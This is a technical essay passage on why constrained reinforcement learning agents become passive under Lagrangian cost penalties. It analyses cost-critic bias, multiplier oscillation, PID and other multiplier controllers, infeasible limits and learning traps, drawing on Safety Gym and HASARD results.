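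Several papers report that cost is hard to estimate, but they don't show that the errors are concentrated on movement. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which trains agents with a learned model of their environment, reports that the cost critic has trouble learning because costs are sparse and unevenly distributed. The critic can also predict a slightly positive cost in completely safe states. This error would discourage movement only if it were larger for moving than for standing still, because an equal error for every action wouldn't affect the policy. Researchers could check this by placing a robot in open space early in training and comparing the critic's predictions for moving and standing still.

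Steering is even harder when the agent can't see the hazards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained Safety Gym robots from camera images. On PointPush1, their robot stayed within the cost limit but hardly improved its return. They attribute this to the box, which blocks the robot's view while it pushes. Agents that used sensor readings instead of images got much higher returns, which supports this explanation. In the model, a robot with a blocked view has trouble raising q, so lowering p is one of the few ways left to reduce its cost.

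Another conjecture is that a penalty incurred near a few hazard zones could shrink the robot's actions across the whole floor because this takes only a small change to the policy network's weights. The network computes an action from internal features, using the same final weights in every situation. Halving those weights (and any constant term) halves the average action everywhere. To slow the robot only near hazards, the network needs features that respond to hazards, which it may have to learn first.

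This effect would look like the sluggish robot from the earlier example. Testing for it would require recording how large the robot's actions are in open space during training, ideally for both a network that shares all its weights across situations and one with a separate part for situations near hazards.

### Cost critics that predict too little cost

Published measurements show that off-policy algorithms, which reuse stored experience, tend to underestimate costs. This is evidence against the idea that cost critics generally exaggerate the danger of moving.

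Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* why cost estimates can be too low. When λ is positive, training favors actions with a low estimated cost. Some of these actions are safe, but others have a higher cost than the critic estimates. The critic then uses these estimates as targets when it updates its estimates for earlier situations, so the errors accumulate. Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with the average cost of 100 test episodes. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 1,000 episodes and links underestimates in high-cost regions to violations of the cost limit.

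This is evidence against the idea that critics overestimate every cost. Credit assignment could still be a problem, because a critic can underestimate the danger close to a hazard and still overestimate the danger of driving across open space. PPO-Lagrangian is also less prone to this bias, because it estimates advantages from fresh episodes.

Wu and colleagues' remedy might itself discourage movement. They train several cost critics and raise the estimated cost by a margin that grows as the critics' estimates diverge. The agent then prefers actions for which the estimates are close. The estimates are likely to diverge most for unfamiliar actions, so the margin could discourage exploration, though that is an inference from the method.

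Underestimating costs can also directly cause the return to collapse. Simsir and colleagues used a Lagrangian version of SAC (soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm) as one of their baselines. Its cost critic predicts a discounted sum of costs, whose true value must lie between 0 and 100 because the cost is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Without a lower bound, the critic's estimates fell to about −800, and the run's return collapsed.

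The collapse makes sense because the policy maximizes estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, so a negative cost estimate acts as a bonus. At λ = 0.5, for example, an estimate of −800 adds 400 points to an action's score, far more than any reward in a navigation task. The agent then chooses actions based on the critic's errors instead of pursuing the goal. Simsir and colleagues fixed this by not letting the estimate go below zero.

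They report this failure and another in a note on the baseline's settings. On PointGoal1, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the return to about zero. The critic's learning rate was 0.001, so the original policy changed far more slowly than the critic. This may be because a faster policy learns to avoid movement before the critic has learned which movements are dangerous. But a fast policy can fail in other ways, and neither result shows whether the robots stood still or wandered uselessly.

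Using the same critic to set the multiplier λ can cause further trouble. Hogewind and colleagues found that when they did this, the bias in their cost critic kept the agent from learning safe policies. They switched to updating λ from the actual cost of each training episode, as the standard PPO-Lagrangian rule does. Their agents were unsafe rather than passive, but a critic that overestimated cost would push λ up instead of down.

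### Multipliers that spread into open space

A single multiplier applies to the whole floor, but it adds no penalty in open space, where the cost signal is zero. Some newer methods are designed to keep the agent safe in every situation instead of limiting the average cost, so they use a separate multiplier for each situation. There are infinitely many possible situations, so a neural network computes the multiplier from the agent's current one. If that network generalizes badly, it can put a heavy penalty on safe places.

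Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that, in practice, the penalty on a hazard can spread to safe areas nearby. When the agent violates a safety constraint near a hazard, the standard update raises the multiplier there by changing the network's weights. Those weights also affect the multiplier in neighboring situations, so the penalty can rise in safe ones too. Later updates can also erase penalties that are still needed.

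One piece of evidence is a set of maps of the multiplier across a Goal task at different speeds. At high speed, a network trained with the standard update assigned a high risk everywhere, to safe areas as well as hazards. Such a network would penalize an agent for moving fast anywhere, which is very close to penalizing movement itself.

A correct map also changes with speed, but the direction of the change depends on where the robot is. In the network trained with ALaM, Zhang and colleagues' method, the multiplier rose with speed around the hazards, because a fast robot needs more room to brake, and fell with speed inside them, because a fast robot leaves sooner.

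The maps show multipliers rather than movement, and agents rarely reached the highest speeds during training, so the standard network was partly extrapolating. An ablation gives firmer evidence about the update. ALaM first calculates what the multiplier should be in each situation, then trains the network to reproduce those values. Zhang and colleagues replaced this with the standard gradient update, left the rest of the method unchanged, and retrained the agent. Across five seeds, training oscillated more, and the agents did worse on both return and cost. This shows that how the network learns its multipliers matters, but not that agents with the standard update moved less.

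Zhang and colleagues also loosened the safety requirement to prevent overly conservative policies, allowing a predicted future cost of 0.1 instead of 0. True future cost is never negative, so with a requirement of exactly zero, accurate predictions would never cause the update to lower a multiplier. If the critic predicted even a tiny cost in a safe place, as *SafeDreamer* reports that critics do, the multiplier there would keep rising.

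### When cost outweighs reward in the update

A large multiplier λ makes the combined score A_R − λA_C large, which can change the network's weights abruptly enough to destabilize training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, the same rescaling Spoor and colleagues used.

The rescaling divides the reward and cost gradients by the same factor, so it doesn't change the direction of the update or the thresholds of 0.08 and 0.4 in the two-variable model. It could still plausibly contribute to passivity by making the reward gradient smaller. In open space the cost advantage should be close to zero, so only the reward gradient favors movement, and at λ = 4 the rescaling reduces that gradient to a fifth. However, Adam, a widely used optimizer, adjusts each step to the recent size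 of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor.

The size of λ relative to reward probably matters more than the rescaling. At λ = 4, a false cost advantage of 0.1 cancels a true reward advantage of 0.4, whether or not the program divides both terms by 5. Small errors in the cost estimate that are harmless at a low λ can therefore stop an agent from moving in open space at a high λ. Training agents at the same fixed λ with and without the rescaling would show whether the rescaling itself has an effect.

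Normalizing the scores can weaken reward in a similar way. Some algorithms run a group of attempts at the same task and divide each attempt's score by the spread of scores in the group. If the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward before dividing, a large λ increases the spread, so differences in reward count for less. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot control models that take images and instructions as input, normalizes reward and cost separately before combining them.

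An ablation by Simsir and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of weighing cost directly against reward. Their method, RADPO, trains a policy that proposes 32 candidate actions and learns to imitate the better ones. RADPO normally subtracts predicted risk from the reward before scoring the candidates. In one variant, they left the reward unchanged and subtracted λ times the cost advantage from each candidate's score. The variant's return dropped sharply and then partly recovered on CarGoal1, and dropped permanently on PointCircle1.

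The variant also used a different kind of cost critic, which could have caused the drop in return. But another variant used that kind of critic while still subtracting the predicted cost from the reward, and its return on PointCircle1 was comparable to RADPO's. This suggests that the drop came from where the penalty entered the calculation. The program limited both advantages to between −3 and 3 but allowed λ to reach 10, so the cost term could be ten times as large as the reward term. In a velocity task with the simulated cheetah, however, the first variant kept a higher return than RADPO while staying near the cost limit. Simsir and colleagues recorded only return and cost in these runs, so the drops on the navigation tasks could reflect either stopping or aimless movement.

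### Loss of random exploration

PPO agents usually explore by drawing each action at random from a distribution around the average action that the policy network outputs. This noise can make a robot near a hazard swerve into it even when the average action would have taken the robot safely past. The cost penalty therefore favors less noise.

Many PPO implementations learn a single noise level for the robot's actions and use it in every situation. If training lowers this level because of contacts near hazards, the robot also explores less in open space. Some algorithms counter this with an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping actions random. Simsir and colleagues set this bonus to zero in their PPO-Lagrangian baseline, so nothing in the objective directly rewarded random actions.

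This may lead to passivity, though that is a conjecture. Less noise isn't harmful in itself, since a skilled robot can pass hazards more precisely without it and continue at full speed. But it is a danger to a robot whose average action has already shrunk to almost nothing, because noise is then the main source of its movement and of any experience from which it could learn to steer. In the two-variable model, noise keeps p slightly above zero, so the derivative for avoidance doesn't vanish. Holding the noise at a fixed level throughout training would test the conjecture. If it is correct, passive agents should recover more often.

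## Passivity that passes when the multiplier comes down

Most of these effects get stronger as λ rises, and λ often rises further than it needs to. An agent that stopped moving because λ was too high should start again once λ comes down. If this usually happens, passivity is a phase of training, and the designer only has to wait for it to pass.

### Retreat and return

The argument follows one swing of the multiplier:

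1. The agent learns the task under little or no penalty, and its cost goes far above the limit.
2. λ keeps growing while the agent improves, and stops only when cost has come down to d.
3. By then λ is higher than the value that would just hold cost at the limit. The agent keeps retreating, and its cost drops below d.
4. λ starts to fall, but for a while it is still high enough that moving less pays.
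5. Eventually moving more pays again, and cost climbs back toward the limit. An agent that has learned to steer in the meantime can be much more active at the same cost. One that hasn't goes through the swing again.

λ can climb much faster than it comes down. Even a motionless agent lowers it by only ηd per cycle, and the rise has no such cap. On PointButton1, unconstrained PPO has a cost of about 150. One cycle at that cost under a limit of 25 raises λ by 125η, and the agent then needs at least five cycles without a single contact to undo it. Under a limit of 10, it needs fourteen. Tight limits should therefore prolong the passive phase, which may be part of the reason that Spoor and colleagues' PointGoal1 agents earned less than they could have at a limit of 10.

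When the cost limit is zero, λ can never fall. HASARD includes versions of its tasks with this limit, where a violation also ends the episode or brings a severe penalty. Tomilin and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian agents in these versions consistently chose the action that does nothing. Their return was 0.15 or less on four of the six tasks, although in Precipice Plunge they learned to climb to the bottom of the cave without falling. Agents with a fixed penalty also chose to do nothing, so a multiplier that can't fall doesn't fully explain the passivity.

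### Why the multiplier peaks late

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* points out that the standard multiplier update is what control engineers call an *integral controller*, one that responds to the running total of past errors, and that such controllers are prone to oscillating around their target.

A toy model shows why. Suppose that a multiplier of λ* would hold cost at the limit, and that the agent's cost c falls whenever λ is above λ* and rises whenever it is below:

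change in c per cycle = −k(λ − λ*)

change in λ per cycle = η(c − d)

If the steps are small, the solution is a pair of waves:

c = d + A cos(ωt)

λ = λ* + A√(η/k) sin(ωt), with ω = √(kη)

Let the limit be 25, A = 20, η = 0.01 and k = 1. One full swing then takes 63 training cycles:

| Training cycle | Cost | λ − λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0, rising |
| 16 | 25, falling | 2 |
| 31 | 5 | 0, falling |
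| 47 | 25, rising | −2 |
| 63 | 45 | 0, rising |

The multiplier λ lags the cost by a quarter of a swing. It peaks just as cost falls back to the limit of 25, when no further reduction is necessary. Because λ is still above λ*, cost keeps falling for the next 16 cycles, reaching its low of 5 as λ returns to λ*. If cost tracks activity, the agent is least active 16 cycles after the multiplier peaks. A run of 330 cycles, like those in the original Safety Gym benchmark, would contain about five such swings.

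Stooke and colleagues saw this pattern in DoggoButton1, a level 1 Button task with the four-legged robot. Under a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, and the return rose and fell with the cost. The robot may have temporarily become passive each time, or it may have repeatedly lost and relearned how to walk. They also found oscillations, or an overshoot in cost that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

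The toy model also predicts that a larger step size η makes the swings faster. The multiplier's swing is √(η/k) times as large as the cost's, so a larger η makes the cost swing less and the multiplier swing more. When Stooke and colleagues raised the step size, the swings in cost did become smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the return fell.

Swings in the toy model go on forever because nothing damps them. For the general case, Stooke and colleagues start from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which damping comes from curvature, measured by the second derivatives of the objective plus λ times those of the constraint. If that sum is positive in every direction, the oscillations die out. The linear program behind the zero duality gap has no curvature, since return and cost are both linear in the occupation measure. This linearity guarantees that the right multiplier exists,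 but it also removes a source of damping that would help training settle on it. Neural networks don't adjust occupation measures directly, and their training may have some damping of its own, but the theory gives no general reason to count on it.

### Proportional and derivative terms

A PID controller adds two terms to the running total. In the version for multipliers:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

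I is the running total of excess cost, which never goes below zero. ∂ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if cost has fallen. K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the standard update with K_I in place of η.

In the toy model, the proportional term damps the oscillations. At K_P = 2√(η/k), which is 0.2 with the numbers above, cost crosses the limit at most once before it settles. The term should also shorten a retreat. If the limit is 25 and cost falls to 5, the proportional term immediately lowers the multiplier by 4, whereas the integral term would need at least 16 cycles to lower it as much. On DoggoGoal2, Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise across a wide range of step sizes, while the return stayed relatively high.

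The derivative term raises the penalty when cost is increasing, even if cost is still below the limit. That can prevent a violation, but it might also prolong passivity. When an agent resumes work after a retreat, its cost rises, so the derivative term penalizes the recovery. In one experiment on PointGoal1, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 after five million steps. With derivative control, the agent's cost rose toward the new limit more gradually. They considered this an advantage because it gives people monitoring the system time to step in. They didn't report whether the robot's movement also recovered more slowly.

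### Maps of a retreat

HASARD provides the most direct evidence that passivity can be temporary. Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent with a PID-controlled multiplier for 100 million steps on level 1 of Remedy Rush and drew heatmaps of where it walked at five points, each covering the most recent 1,000 episodes. At first the agent explored at random and often ran into walls. It then learned to cross the level and collect items greedily, with a high return and a high cost. By the third heatmap it had restricted its movements, which brought its cost below the limit. It later ventured out again while keeping cost low, and by the end it earned a consistently high return within the limit.

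The final scores support this account. After 500 million steps, agents of this type had an average return of 38.19 at a cost of 4.90, against a limit of 5. Unconstrained PPO had an average return of 50.78 at a cost of 52.44. The constrained agents kept three quarters of that return at less than a tenth of the cost. If idling incurs no cost, the mixture line between idling and unconstrained PPO gives a return of only 4.7 at a cost of 4.90, so these agents clearly avoided harmful items selectively.

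The heatmaps are still weak evidence about the cause. They show one method on one task, at moments that Tomilin and colleagues chose, with no figure for distance walked and no curve of λ on the same time axis. Without that curve, two explanations fit the maps equally well. The multiplier may have come down, or the agent may have learned to steer so well that moving was worthwhile even at the same multiplier, as the two-variable model allows. Under the toy model, if overshoot caused the retreat, movement should reach its lowest point about a quarter of a cycle after λ peaks, so checking for that lag could help. A more decisive experiment would freeze λ during the retreat and continue training. If the agent still became active, the falling multiplier was not essential.

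This agent retreated even though it already had the controller meant to damp overshoot. Either the damping was incomplete or agents retreat for another reason, such as learning to stop before they learn to steer.

The paper's other heatmaps don't show another case of an agent retreating and then returning. In Precipice Plunge, the unconstrained agent leaps straight down the cave while the PID agent follows the winding path, a clear case of selective avoidance. In Detonator's Dilemma, the agent shoots explosive barrels among neutral creatures. It moves from the center of the map to the lower region and then to one corner, without any obvious withdrawal.

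Armament Burden is the closest case to lasting passivity. The agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs a cost for overloading itself, and on level 3 it must also avoid acid pits and worthless decoy items. After 100 million steps on level 3, the PID agent stayed mainly around its starting area. The penalty may not be the cause, because unconstrained PPO, which has no penalty, also did poorly on this level. By the end of the main experiments, it earned only 1.99, compared with 2.78 for PID agents.

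### Does better control of the multiplier raise the return?

If overshoot makes agents passive, then damping the multiplier should raise the return without raising the cost. Stooke and colleagues came close to a clean test of this in DoggoButton1. With a very large integral step, the multiplier jumped between its extremes over the first 500 cycles, so reward had almost no weight in some updates. With a smaller step and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady. Both settings removed most of the oscillation in cost, but the jumping multiplier gave a lower return, even late in a run of 40 million steps. Erratic penalties therefore reduced the return even without large swings in cost.

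In HASARD, agents with a PID-controlled multiplier earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian agents in all 18 combinations of task and level, and had a lower cost in 16 of them. The table gives the results for Remedy Rush, where the cost limit is 5. The last column is calculated from unconstrained PPO's results on each level, assuming that an idle agent earns no reward and picks up nothing.

| Level | Multiplier | Return | Cost | Return on the mixture line |
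|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 36.37 | 5.25 | 5.1 |
| 1 | PID | 38.19 | 4.90 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Standard | 28.75 | 5.72 | 5.7 |
| 2 | PID | 32.92 | 5.15 | 5.1 |
| 3 | Standard | 8.02 | 9.74 | 7.6 |
| 3 | PID | 13.51 | 5.14 | 4.0 |

On level 1, the standard update did almost as well as PID, so any overshoot did little lasting damage. On level 3, the PID agents earned 68% more reward at about half the cost. The standard agents' cost there was nearly twice the limit, which is odd for passive agents, and their result lies almost exactly on the mixture line. Tomilin and colleagues averaged the last ten data points of five training runs, and they describe PPO-Lagrangian's behavior on this level as fluctuating. The average could therefore combine passive agents with reckless ones. But a consistently clumsy policy would give the same average reward and cost, and only the individual data points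 could distinguish the two explanations.

Two other results in HASARD make the passivity explanation less certain. In Collateral Damage, the agent stands still by design and fires rockets at moving targets, yet PID raised its return on level 1 from 29.09 to 43.27. That gain can't have come from more movement, although an agent can also be passive by firing less. On level 3 of Remedy Rush, a person averaged a return of 36.91 at a cost of 4.22 over ten episodes. The PID agents' return of 13.51 is far below what the cost limit allows, so damping recovered only a small part of the missing return.

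A steadier multiplier can also help for reasons unrelated to passivity. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) trained PPO-Lagrangian agents on a simulated driving task with λ fixed at either 1 or 5. A policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but worse at λ = 5. So a constant learning rate is wrong much of the time while λ swings, and Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the rate as λ grows. PID doesn't always help, though. In the CSPO experiments on PointGoal, it cut the return by more than two thirds.

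*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea further by applying active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to the multiplier. ADRC is an engineering method that estimates the combined effect of everything pushing a system off course and corrects for it. Here, the method treats shifts in the policy and noise in the cost estimates as one disturbance, which a small filter estimates from recent costs. It also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and descends smoothly to d. This should reduce overshoot, because the running total counts only cost above the moving target. An agent that starts at a cost of 100 under a limit of 25 doesn't build up a large penalty before it has had time to learn.

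On RacecarGoal, a Goal task with a simulated racing car, PPO with the standard multiplier exceeded the cost limit during 81% of training. PID reduced this to 72% and ADRC to 47%. On CarPush, the three figures were 68%, 62% and 42%. These figures suggest that the slow multiplier's main fault on these tasks was that it penalized cost too little. A nearly idle agent would stay far below the limit on these tasks, so the standard agents on RacecarGoal could have been idle for at most about a fifth of training, on average.

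The effect on return was mixed. Zhang and colleagues give final scores for Swimmer, a velocity task. With PPO, replacing PID with ADRC changed the return from 30.10 to 29.39 and the cost from 22.44 to 16.77. With TRPO, the return rose from 28.72 to 36.32 while the cost fell slightly, from 21.34 to 19.03. Only the TRPO result fits the passivity explanation, and a speed-limited swimmer is a poor test of whether robots explore a room.

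Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the running total altogether. In each cycle their method calculates a new multiplier from the latest batch of episodes. Unless the result hits zero or a cap of 10, it satisfies:

λ = β(c + m − d)

Here c is the batch's average cost, and m is an average cost weighted toward episodes with a high penalized score (return minus λ times cost). The constant β is 0.1 by default. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c, and the formula becomes β(2c − d). With a cost limit d of 25, a cost of 25 gives a multiplier of 2.5, and any cost below 12.5 gives zero. An agent that stops moving therefore loses its penalty in the next cycle, because none carries over from earlier cycles. If passivity comes mainly from the multiplier falling slowly, this method should nearly eliminate it.

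On level 3 of Remedy Rush, Yu and colleagues' agents had a return of 26.21 at a cost of 4.48, almost double the PID agents' return at a lower cost. On level 2 they had a return of 44.02 at a cost of 4.67, compared with PID's 32.92 at 5.15. This is the strongest support for the idea that slow multipliers limit agents' returns. However, Yu and colleagues ran their own method and took the other HASARD results from archived runs, so differences in code or tuning may have contributed to the gap.

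Recovery from passivity alone can't explain their results on Armament Burden. On level 1 their agents earned 19.46, about twice the 9.68 earned by unconstrained PPO, which never had a penalty to make it passive. Overloading slows the agent down in this task, so their agents probably learned something useful about carrying weapons from the cost signal.

Yu and colleagues reran PPO-Lagrangian on velocity tasks and logged its multiplier. On the four-legged Ant, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in 39% of updates during training, and their method did so in 7%, but the final returns were almost identical, at 3,206 and 3,200. Their multiplier also changed about eleven times as much per update, so a multiplier doesn't have to be steady to control cost well. When they varied β, the average change in the multiplier grew ninefold, but the return never changed by more than 4%. This is good evidence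 that a fluctuating multiplier does little harm on Ant. It may do more harm on tasks where the agent has to find its way around hazards, since a walker can respond to a speed penalty by slowing down a little.

### If the multiplier never settles

Waiting solves the problem only if the multiplier's swings die out. If they continue, the agent becomes passive again each time the multiplier rises, and whether the final agent is passive depends on when the designer stops training.

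Average cost can look fine in the meantime. In each cycle, λ ends up at least η(c − d) higher than before, where a negative number means a fall. Adding this up over T cycles gives:

average of (c − d) ≤ (λ_T − λ_0) / (ηT)

If λ goes from 0 to 2 in 330 cycles with η = 0.01, the average cost over the run is at most about 0.6 above the cost limit, however much the cost varies between cycles. As long as λ stays bounded, the average converges to the cost limit or below, even if λ never converges.

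But a designer usually deploys one *snapshot*, the policy as it was at one moment of training. In the toy model, a snapshot from the bottom of a swing has a cost of 5, and one from the top has a cost of 45. The average cost over all snapshots meets the limit exactly, but half of them exceed it. The other half are safe, though some may be nearly idle. The designer could reproduce the average by keeping many snapshots and drawing one at random for each episode. If the snapshots alternate between idle and reckless, however, this only gives her a point on the mixture line, which she could also have reached by choosing at random between an idle policy and a reckless one.

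Convergence theorems don't always cover the snapshot the designer needs. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for the best multiplier that occurs during training, but not for the last one. Longer training also doesn't eliminate two terms in their bound, one proportional to the multiplier's step size and the other equal to the average error from optimizing the policy imperfectly. The designer can't easily tell which multiplier was best, because ranking them requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each.

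Even a settled multiplier may not be enough to determine the agent's behavior, because many policies can score equally well at that value, as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example with three regions. They include the current multipliers in the agent's observations and keep updating them after training, so that the agent goes to a region it has neglected for too long. Applied to hazards, this could produce an agent that stays within the average cost limit but alternates between risky and passive periods for as long as it runs.

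Another approach is to add the missing curvature. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy and multiplier in their method both converge, so the guarantee covers the last snapshot. The proof adds a bonus for random actions to the objective and assumes the policy is stored as a table with a separate entry for each situation. It also requires the multiplier to respond weakly enough to changes in the policy. The method can converge to a point other than the true optimum. A smaller β tightens the bound on lost reward but loosens the bound on excess cost. No such proof covers the neural networks in their experiments.

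For those, the designer can save snapshots of the agent across at least one full swing of λ and run each for a few hundred episodes. She can then discard any whose cost exceeds the limit, pick the one with the highest return, and test it again on new episodes, since the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If the snapshots differ widely in return, the multiplier hasn't settled. If they all have similarly low returns while λ is steady, the agent is passive and more training is unlikely to fix it.

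## Passivity that remains after training

Some agents are still passive at the end of a long run, when further oscillation of the multiplier λ is unlikely to make them active again. The cost limit may be so tight that the best policy within it does very little. The limit may be impossible to meet, in which case λ keeps growing until reward has little influence on training. Or there may be a more active policy within the limit that training has failed to find. The designer needs to know which of these has happened, because better training can't fix the first two problems, and loosening the limit in the third case only adds risk.

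### When the limit leaves little room for work

In the two-variable model, an agent can learn to avoid any fraction of the hazards. Suppose instead that some hazards lie across the only routes to the goals, so that even the most skilled agent can avoid at most 60% of the hazards. If it moves all the time, its cost is 20. To meet the limit of 10, it has to stand still half the time, which gives a return of 8.8. No policy within the limit has a higher return, so this agent is passive because the limit requires it.

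The multiplier would settle at 0.88 in this example. At a constrained optimum, the multiplier equals the extra return that one more unit of cost would allow, which economists call a *shadow price*. If the designer raises the limit from 10 to 11, the agent can move 55% of the time, and its return rises by 0.88.

The designer can check this by retraining the agent with a slightly looser limit and comparing the gain in return per extra unit of cost with λ. If the training program normalizes its advantages, she has to convert the units first. But the check only shows that the agent makes the best use of the skill it has, so a poor policy can also pass. For example, an agent that moves a fifth of the time and avoids no hazards gains 0.4 of return per extra unit of cost, which equals the multiplier at which it neither speeds up nor slows down.

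A more direct test is to look for any policy that earns a higher return within the same cost limit, whether it comes from another algorithm, a hand-written controller or a person. Finding one proves that the limit isn't what keeps the agent's return low, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that the limit is responsible. On level 2 of Remedy Rush, for example, the human player that Tomilin and colleagues recorded averaged a return of 34.72, barely more than the PID agents. The agents therefore seemed close to the highest return possible within the limit, although the player had picked up only 1.22 harmful items per episode and could perhaps have taken more risks. Yu and colleagues later trained agents that stayed within the limit and earned about a third more than the PID agents.

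The best achievable return can only fall or stay the same as the designer tightens the cost limit, so a drop in return after tightening isn't evidence of a training failure. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with higher and lower limits on level 1 of their tasks. Stricter limits gave lower returns, in some tasks out of proportion to the change in the limit, but a perfect learner could produce the same pattern. Spoor and colleagues' frontiers are more useful here because they give the best return found at each cost.

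*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which costly areas block the whole path to the goal. Its experiments move the costly areas around and measure how often the agent reaches its goal safely. If the path is blocked, the highest possible rate is zero, so no policy can beat standing still on that measure. The paper warns against comparing rates directly between layouts, because the highest possible rate depends on the layout.

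### When no policy can meet the limit

Suppose moving obstacles hit an idle robot 12 times per episode, no policy can lower that number, and the limit is 10. Average cost then exceeds the limit by at least 2 in every cycle. With η = 0.01, λ rises by at least 0.02 per cycle indefinitely, reaching at least 6.6 after 330 cycles. As λ grows, reward matters less, until the agent is in effect trained only to minimize cost.

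Such an agent isn't necessarily passive. It will stand still if that is the safest policy, but if obstacles keep coming toward it, the safest policy may be to dodge them constantly while ignoring the goals. A designer who sees only a return of zero can't tell whether the agent is standing still or dodging.

If the multiplier keeps climbing while average cost stays above the limit, the limit may be infeasible. To check, the designer can train a second agent only to minimize cost. If that agent can't get below the limit either, the limit is probably infeasible.

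A cap can hide the warning sign of a growing multiplier. The PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian baselines in *RECREG* (2026) cap the multiplier at 100 and have listed starting values of 10 and 100. A run that starts at 100 can't show any growth. In a plot, a multiplier stuck at its cap looks like one that has settled, so the designer also has to check whether cost is still above the limit. Theory doesn't help much here, since Belouadah and colleagues, for example, also cap the multiplier and assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

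A limit of zero violates that assumption even when the agent could avoid every hazard, because cost can't fall below zero. Tomilin and colleagues designed the HASARD tasks so that agents can always avoid cost. Yet in the zero-limit version of Volcanic Venture, where the agent jumps between platforms above lava, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a return of 1.15 at a cost of 12.49. With the benchmark's step size of 0.01, each update at that cost would raise λ by about 0.12. In the zero-limit version of Remedy Rush, the final cost was only 0.19, but λ should still have been rising because the cost was above zero.

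An agent that explores by acting at random will always make a few mistakes. If the cost limit is zero, λ can't fall after those mistakes raise it. A limit that only a flawless agent can meet is therefore almost as bad for training as an infeasible one.

### Better policies that training misses

A *learning trap* is a policy that training has trouble leaving even though a better one exists within the cost limit. One sign is that the agent earns little reward and stays well below the cost limit, even after λ has had time to fall to zero.

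HASARD contains a probable example. Tomilin and colleagues repeated their level 1 experiments with TRPO in place of PPO. In Armament Burden, most constrained agents end up at a cost of about 50, which appears to be the limit. TRPO with the standard multiplier had a return of 4.06 at a cost of 48.61, while TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier had a return of 0.36 at a cost of 8.18. The limit doesn't explain the PID agents' low return, because they used only about a sixth of it, and TRPO with the standard multiplier had found a policy within it that had eleven times the return.

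When λ is zero, moving more always increases reward in the two-variable model. A real agent can still stay inactive after the penalty is gone, because it learns only from the actions it takes. Suppose its network sets the probability of moving, p, through a logistic function, a standard choice for two-way decisions. The gradient with respect to the network's output is then R·p(1 − p). With R = 20, this gradient is 5 for an agent that moves half the time, but only 0.02 for one that moves a thousandth of the time, so the nearly motionless agent starts to recover 250 times more slowly.

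Recovery is slower still if the agent must complete a long series of actions before it earns any reward, as in Armament Burden, where an occasional random step is not enough to deliver a weapon.

A trapped agent can also use its whole cost allowance, since a clumsy agent may reach the limit after only a little work. The best test for a trap is therefore to start a new run from a better policy with the same limit and update rule. If the new agent keeps its higher return, training can end with two different policies under the same rules, and the first agent was trapped in the worse one. If the return falls back to the old level, something about the rules favors the passive policy.

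### Penalties that never come down

A fixed penalty should make traps harder to escape, because it stays the same no matter how inactive the agent becomes. In the main HASARD experiments, Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with a constant penalty of 1 per harmful item. These agents maximized return minus cost, so we can check whether idling was a good choice under that objective. We calculated the last two columns from the published results for Remedy Rush.

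| Level | Return, fixed penalty | Cost, fixed penalty | Return minus cost, fixed penalty | Return minus cost, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.21 | 6.75 | 21.46 | 33.29 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 27.77 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 8.37 |

On levels 2 and 3, the agents trained with a fixed penalty of 1 did almost nothing. The PID agents' policies would have scored far better under that penalty, although they were trained for a different objective. So a better policy than idleness existed, and the fixed-penalty agents failed to find it.

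The agents may have stopped collecting partly because of the rewards and penalties they faced before they learned to avoid anything. On level 3, unconstrained PPO had a return of 53.16 at a cost of 68.27, so at a penalty of 1, an agent that collects items indiscriminately loses about 15 points per episode and can raise its score to zero by stopping. On level 1, the return from indiscriminate collecting roughly equals the penalty, and a little skill makes collecting worthwhile. But the two are also roughly equal on level 2, where the agents stopped anyway. The periodic darkness on level 2 probably matters too.

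The adaptive agents' multiplier could come down, and it also started at zero, whereas the fixed penalty applied in full from the first step. This comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages. Switching on a fixed penalty of 1 only after an agent has learned to collect health items would show how much delaying the penalty helps.

A fixed penalty doesn't always trap the agent in passivity. On level 2 of Armament Burden, an agent trained with one earned a return of 7.59 at a cost of 6.20, the highest return of any method that stayed within the cost limit. Unconstrained PPO earned only 4.24. In that task, avoiding cost also helps the agent earn reward.

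### Easier levels first

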